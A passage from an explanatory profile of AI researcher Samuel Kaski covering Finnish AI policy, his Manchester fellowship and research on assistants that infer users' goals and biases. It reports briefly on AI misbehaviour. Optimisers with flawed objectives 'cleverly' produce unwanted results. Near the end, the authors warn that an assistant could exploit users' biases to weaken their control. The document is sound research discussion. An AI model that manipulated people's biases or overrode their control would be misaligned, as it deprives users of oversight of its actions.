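One weakness of the comparison is that an investor keeps the returns, whereas anyone can use published research, including companies with far more money than Finland has. Kaski's proposals deal with this mainly through people and partnerships. Researchers who settle in Finland can train students there, start companies and work in joint laboratories with industry. When FCAI won an award in 2022, he said that AI could give small economies a needed boost in efficiency, but that universities and companies would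 have to cooperate more closely. The health project fits his argument less well, because it is a large bet on one application. His case for it is that Finland has data and computing resources that few others can match.

He has also warned against seeing AI as a competition between nations, and asked why he would work "in my own bubble" when he could choose the best partners from anywhere. By April 2026 he was speaking of Europe's "technological sovereignty". These positions are compatible if sovereignty means having enough expertise to be a useful partner, but politicians who pay for an institute may expect more of its benefits to stay in their own country.

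Other Finnish organisations emphasise different priorities. In *Finland can capture a significant share of AI-driven growth*, the public innovation fund Sitra argues that adopting AI is not enough if others control the computing capacity and the data. Sitra holds that much of the value arises where companies train models and build the infrastructure. Kaski also counts LUMI among Finland's advantages, but his first priority has been to attract researchers. In *The only way that AI can provide a new source of wealth*, VTT objects to efficiency as a goal because it reduces the number of jobs unless new ones appear, and favours innovation instead. This objection applies to Kaski's remark about efficiency, but much less to his plan for the institute, which is to use AI to speed up research and product development.

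### Advisory posts and honours

On 10 October 2019 Kaski joined the Research and Innovation Council, which advises the Finnish government. Prime Minister Antti Rinne chaired the council at the time. Two of the other new members, Antti Vasara of VTT and the investor Ilkka Kivimäki, already sat on FCAI's advisory board, which Vasara chaired.

Aalto University gave FCAI its Pioneering Excellence Award in 2022. Kaski accepted it on 28 September on behalf of the whole team.

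He is also an ELLIS Fellow and was on the ELLIS board by November 2025, when ELLIS's *Meet the Board* (2025) introduced him. He serves on the selection committee of the Millennium Technology Prize, a Finnish award for technological innovation.

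## What took him to Manchester, and how does he think AI should work with people?

Kaski came to the University of Manchester through a professorship it shares with Aalto University. Manchester appointed AI chairs in each of its faculties in 2020, and in November 2021 Magnus Rattray, the director of its data science institute, called Kaski "our new Chair in AI" (University of Manchester, 2021). So he started in 2020 or 2021. He stayed on in Finland as a part-time professor at Aalto and as director of FCAI. He told FCAI that the UK was extremely strong in AI and already a central partner for him.

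In 2021 he also became research director of Manchester's Christabel Pankhurst Institute, which aims to turn research on digital health, AI and advanced materials into health-care products and services. That November ELLIS accepted Manchester as a local unit, which the university planned to twin with the Helsinki unit that Kaski directed. UKRI's *World-leading researchers named as Turing AI fellows* credits him with establishing the Manchester unit and the Centre for AI Fundamentals, which he leads. The centre formally launched on 20 April 2024, according to its *Previous AI News from the Centre*. Its researchers include Mauricio Álvarez, Wei Pan, Mingfei Sun and Anirbit Mukherjee. The University of Manchester's *Centre for AI Fundamentals* describes working with people as a fundamental problem of AI, on a level with the mathematics, rather than one to solve afterwards.

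### The Turing fellowship

Much of the money for this work came from a Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowship, which UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state research funder, announced in July 2021. The scheme was meant to keep leading AI researchers in the UK and attract others from abroad. The first five fellows were Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge, Mirella Lapata of Edinburgh, Philip Torr and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, and Kaski. The UK Government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* gives his project's title as "Human-AI Research Teams – Steering AI in Experimental Design and Decision-Making". The project covers treatment decisions in personalised medicine, experiments in synthetic biology and drug design, and digital twins, which are computer models of a particular patient, building or city.

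The University of Oxford's *Global leaders named as Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows* lists the funder's figures as £4.4 million from UKRI and £6.4 million from project partners, who included AstraZeneca, IBM and the Greater London Authority. Both sums were the largest listed for any of the five fellows. FCAI put UKRI's share at "a good 5 million euros", the same amount at the exchange rate of the time, and the contribution from the University of Manchester and the partners at over 10 million euros. Manchester's announcement put that contribution at over 10 million pounds. The partners' £6.4 million was worth about 7.5 million euros, so the rest presumably came from the university, which UKRI did not count as a partner.

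The fellowship's end date is less clear. FCAI said the funding would last five years. The University of Manchester lists two projects under Kaski that began on 1 October 2021, one ending on 30 September 2026 and the other on 31 March 2027. In November 2025 the Centre for AI Fundamentals was still advertising three research posts on the fellowship, according to its *AI News*, so the later date may be right.

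Kaski said that for a researcher looking for new discoveries, "positive feedback is a rare treat", and that it is much more common to hear that an idea is bad.

### Why not just tell the machine what you want?

The fellowship starts from what Kaski sees as a limitation of current AI, that a person has to specify the goal in detail before the system can help. His example is drug design. Programs can propose new molecules if a chemist supplies an objective function, a formula that scores each candidate. A good formula is hard to write, and with a flawed one "the intelligent system will very cleverly produce results we do not want", he said in the University of Manchester's *New Human-AI Research Teams could be the future of research* (2021). Suppose a chemist asks for molecules that bind strongly to a protein but forgets to require that they dissolve in water. A weak search might still find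 a usable molecule by chance, but a powerful one will find the strongest binders, even if they are useless as drugs.

In *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design*, De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski (2021) propose an assistant that helps while the designer is working and learns about the goal from what the designer does. They argue that questioning designers about their goals first and then letting the machine take over suits design badly, because designers work out what they want by trial and error. Antti Oulasvirta studies human-computer interaction at Aalto, and Sebastiaan De Peuter was a researcher in Kaski's group.

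Such an assistant needs a user model, an explicit model of what a person wants, knows and tends to get wrong. Interactive intent modelling used a simple one, a model of the searcher's interests. In the abstract for a talk, *Probabilistic Modelling With the Experts*, Kaski wrote that treating differences between people as random noise had given promising results in restricted settings, but that richer behaviour requires richer models.

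His group tries to build these user models from theories of human cognition, so the assistant does not have to learn everything about a person from scratch. The group also allows for people who behave strategically, according to Aalto University's *Research of the Probabilistic Machine Learning Group*. Someone who knows a system learns from their clicks may click just to steer the system, so the user model has to include the person's beliefs about it. Tomi Peltola, Mustafa Mert Çelikok, Pedram Daee and Kaski worked on this in 2019. Çelikok, Pierre-Alexandre Murena and Kaski later wrote about why tools for building statistical models need a model of their user.

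### Inferring a goal from a choice

Suppose someone is planning a day out, and the assistant starts by assuming they are equally likely to want art or nature. The person picks a gallery. Someone who wants art would make that choice with probability 0.8, and someone who wants nature with probability 0.2. Bayesian inference multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for art and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for nature. Dividing 0.4 by the total of 0.5 gives an 80 per cent probability that the person wants art.

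If the person often overlooks options, such as a park on the far side of the map, choosing the gallery is weaker evidence of their taste. With likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4, the same calculation gives only a 60 per cent probability that they prefer art. An assistant that mistook this person for a careful planner would be too confident about their taste and fill the day with galleries.

In practice the assistant isn't told the person's goal or bias, so it has to track the probability of every combination. If it starts with even odds on both, seeing the person choose the gallery raises the probability that they prefer art to 70 per cent but leaves the probability that they are careful at 50. The assistant can learn more by suggesting the park, which a nature lover who had overlooked it will probably accept and an art lover will probably refuse. Good advice can therefore help the person and also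 give the assistant evidence about their goal and bias.

De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, turned this into a method called AI-advised decision-making. The assistant suggests an action, and the person either takes it or does something else. In their model of the person, the probability of switching to the suggestion is

p = exp(βΔ) / (1 + exp(βΔ))

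where Δ is how much better the suggestion looks to the person than their own idea, and β is how reliably they pick the better of two options. With β = 1, a suggestion that looks better by 2 points succeeds 88 per cent of the time, and one that looks worse by 2 points succeeds 12 per cent of the time. With β = 0 the person tosses a coin. The value is the one the person sees, so a biased person may turn down advice that would in fact help.

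The assistant chooses its advice by simulating many possible futures. For each one, it draws a goal and a bias at random according to its current probabilities, then works out how a person with that goal and bias would respond. This lets it take into account what a response would reveal about the person, as well as how useful the suggestion would be immediately.

### Advice against automation

De Peuter and Kaski tested the method on two problems with simulated users. In the first, a user chose among 100 attractions for a trip of at most 12 hours. The assistant did not know which of 20 topics the user liked or how much they minded paying for admission. About half the users also had an anchoring bias, a reluctance to change a plan much, so they would not consider any attraction more than 500 metres from their current route. The researchers ran the experiment 75 times. From 18 interactions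 onwards, users with an advising assistant had significantly better trips than users with no help or with systems that learned the goal and then took over. A hybrid assistant that could also change the plan directly was ahead from 8 interactions.

The second problem was managing stocks of three products over 50 time steps, for users who were too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand. Over 20 runs, users averaged 123.7 points unassisted and 185.5 with advice. The best system that watched the user and then took over earned 165.6. Automation that knew the true goal from the start, the best case for a machine, earned 187.6, only slightly more than users with advice.

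De Peuter and Kaski think the main reason is that the user can ignore bad advice, whereas a bad automatic decision takes effect. They found that advice also gave slightly better estimates of the goal, but the difference was too small to explain the results. However, advice takes up more of the user's time. In the stock problem, when users could make only a few decisions themselves, automating from the start without consulting them worked best. Advice alone did best only when the user made all 50 decisions.

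Modelling the bias also helped. In the trip experiment, assistants that assumed either that every user had the anchoring bias or that none did fell significantly behind after 11 interactions.

### Can behaviour separate goals from errors?

De Peuter and Kaski cite a general argument made by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann in 2018 as showing that observing people is not always enough to identify both their goals and their biases. For example, someone who orders tea every morning may like tea, or may like coffee and make the same mistake every day.

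Their method avoids the problem by assuming that the assistant already has information about which actions are possible and what they lead to, which family of goals the user's goal belongs to, and what form the biases can take. In the trip experiment, a user's enjoyment depends on topics and prices, and distance matters only through the time it uses up. If a user keeps refusing a cheap, well-matched attraction 600 metres away when there is plenty of time, the model can explain the refusals as anchoring bias. A real tourist might refuse because they dislike walking, but the model doesn't include avoiding a walk among the user's possible goals.

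The simulated users in the experiments behaved according to the same type of model that the assistant used to interpret them. The experiments therefore show that inference works when the assumptions are right, but not how often they are right for people. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they did not test what happens when the model of the user is wrong, and that nobody is likely to have a perfect model of humans. Advice gives some protection because the tourist can refuse it, but only if people tend to recognise bad advice.

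The method also doesn't fully match the argument for the fellowship. Kaski argues for assistants because goals are uncertain and change as the work goes on, but in these experiments the user's goal is hidden and does not change.

### Chemists in the loop

Kaski's work on molecules brings the idea closer to practice. His main partner in it is Ola Engkvist of the drug company AstraZeneca, who also has a post at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Their teams used REINVENT, an open-source program that writes molecules as strings of characters and learns to produce ones that score highly. Normally a chemist writes the scoring function, looks at the results and adjusts the function by hand. This is slow because the program may produce thousands of molecules and the chemist's aims conflict. For example, making a molecule more soluble can make the body break it down faster.

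Sundin, Voronov and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design*, had a program learn the scoring function from a chemist's reactions. In their first task, which used a simulated chemist, the program started with the seven properties that mattered, such as molecular weight, and had to learn the range of values the chemist wanted for each. It showed the chemist molecules, received a yes or no for each, and updated its probabilities for the limits of each range. After 110 answers, the new molecules already scored significantly better than those REINVENT produced without a scoring function.

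In the second task, the program had no formula to adjust and had to learn from ratings alone which molecules act on the dopamine receptor DRD2, a protein in the brain. It chose what to show by Thompson sampling, which draws one possible explanation of the ratings at random, with likelier ones drawn more often, and shows the molecule that would be best if that explanation were true. Like the keyword ranking in interactive intent modelling, this makes the program explore while its predictions are still uncertain. With a simulated chemist who made no errors, the average predicted activity of the new molecules, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached 0.6 in fewer than 70 queries and came close to 0.8 in fewer than 170. With very noisy answers, it took up to 190 queries to reach 0.6, and Thompson sampling was no longer significantly better than picking molecules at random.

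Sundin and colleagues then replaced the simulation with a real medicinal chemist, who rated 100 molecules in each of three runs. Average predicted activity rose from 0.18 to 0.52. In the best run it rose from 0.33 to 0.85, but in another it did not improve because the randomly chosen starting molecules were poor. The chemist found the best run easier to judge because it contained more active molecules.

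This is encouraging evidence that a real expert can teach such a program by answering a tolerable number of questions. However, the test involved one person, a co-author of the article. Another computer model, trained on a large set of known molecules, judged the results, and nobody made or measured the molecules. Nahal, Menke and colleagues continued this work with Engkvist and Kaski in *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation* (2024). The same group also built Metis, a program that lets chemists give feedback on generated molecules.

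### The ERC grant and unfamiliar conditions

Kaski's next large project uses experts for a different purpose. In 2025 he won an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers across Europe. The grant is worth 2.5 million euros and was the only one in that round to go to Finland, according to Tech.eu's *Finland's new AI powerhouse*. The five-year project is about out-of-distribution failure, in which a model fails because a situation is unlike its training data.

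A model works if its training data represent the conditions in which people will use it, but "that seldom holds, because life happens", Kaski said in FCAI's *A revolution for R&D with the missing link of machine learning*. Research is an extreme case, because making something new means going beyond the existing data. Collecting more data may be too expensive or impossible, so he proposes asking an expert in the field, while taking up as little of their time as possible.

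Suppose a laboratory has measured an enzyme's output at 20, 30 and 40 degrees and got 20, 30 and 40 units. A model that has learned this pattern predicts 60 units at 60 degrees. A biochemist knows that many enzymes lose their shape and stop working at such temperatures. Asking the biochemist one question can prevent a failed experiment, if the model can detect that 60 degrees is outside the range of its data and can use the answer.

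The project sets this inside engineers' design-build-test-learn cycle. Kaski wants to add a faster inner cycle, in which the model tries out designs in simulation and learns from the results and the expert's answers to its questions before anyone builds anything. He also hopes to extend this to groups of experts whose aims change as they work together.

His group had already worked on the problem by improving the models themselves. In 2022 Trung Trinh, Markus Heinonen, Luigi Acerbi and Kaski published a type of Bayesian neural network designed to cope with changes in its inputs. With Andrea Ganna and others, Kaski also worked on health prediction models that share what they learn across tasks with similar causes. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) cites that work and adds feedback from an expert. Meta-learning uses many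 earlier tasks to learn a new one from few examples, which is risky when the new task differs from the old ones in ways the data do not reveal. An expert may know about the difference, but experts also learn from experience, so their intuition can fail in truly new conditions for the same reason a model does.

### Keeping people involved

Kaski told FCAI that he is working towards a future in which "humans are involved one way or the other", and that the most interesting scientific question is then "how do we automate with humans explicitly in the loop". He thinks part of the answer is that results must be useful and make sense to the people who receive them, whether scientists or people using an assistant on their phone. He also thinks AI needs something like what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want and believe.

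Kaski's most specific comments on risk are in the ethical statement of his paper with De Peuter. The two write that because people can refuse advice, it is a promising solution to the value alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what people actually want. They add that an assistant that gives advice has to be understandable, because it must convince the user. This second argument is weaker, since people can be convinced by things they do not understand.

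De Peuter and Kaski also warn that, in their own approach, an assistant with a highly accurate user model could exploit the person's biases to weaken that person's control. In the trip experiment, the hybrid assistant could already get round the anchoring bias by changing the plan directly. This improved the trips, but the simulated users had no way to stop an assistant that automated badly.
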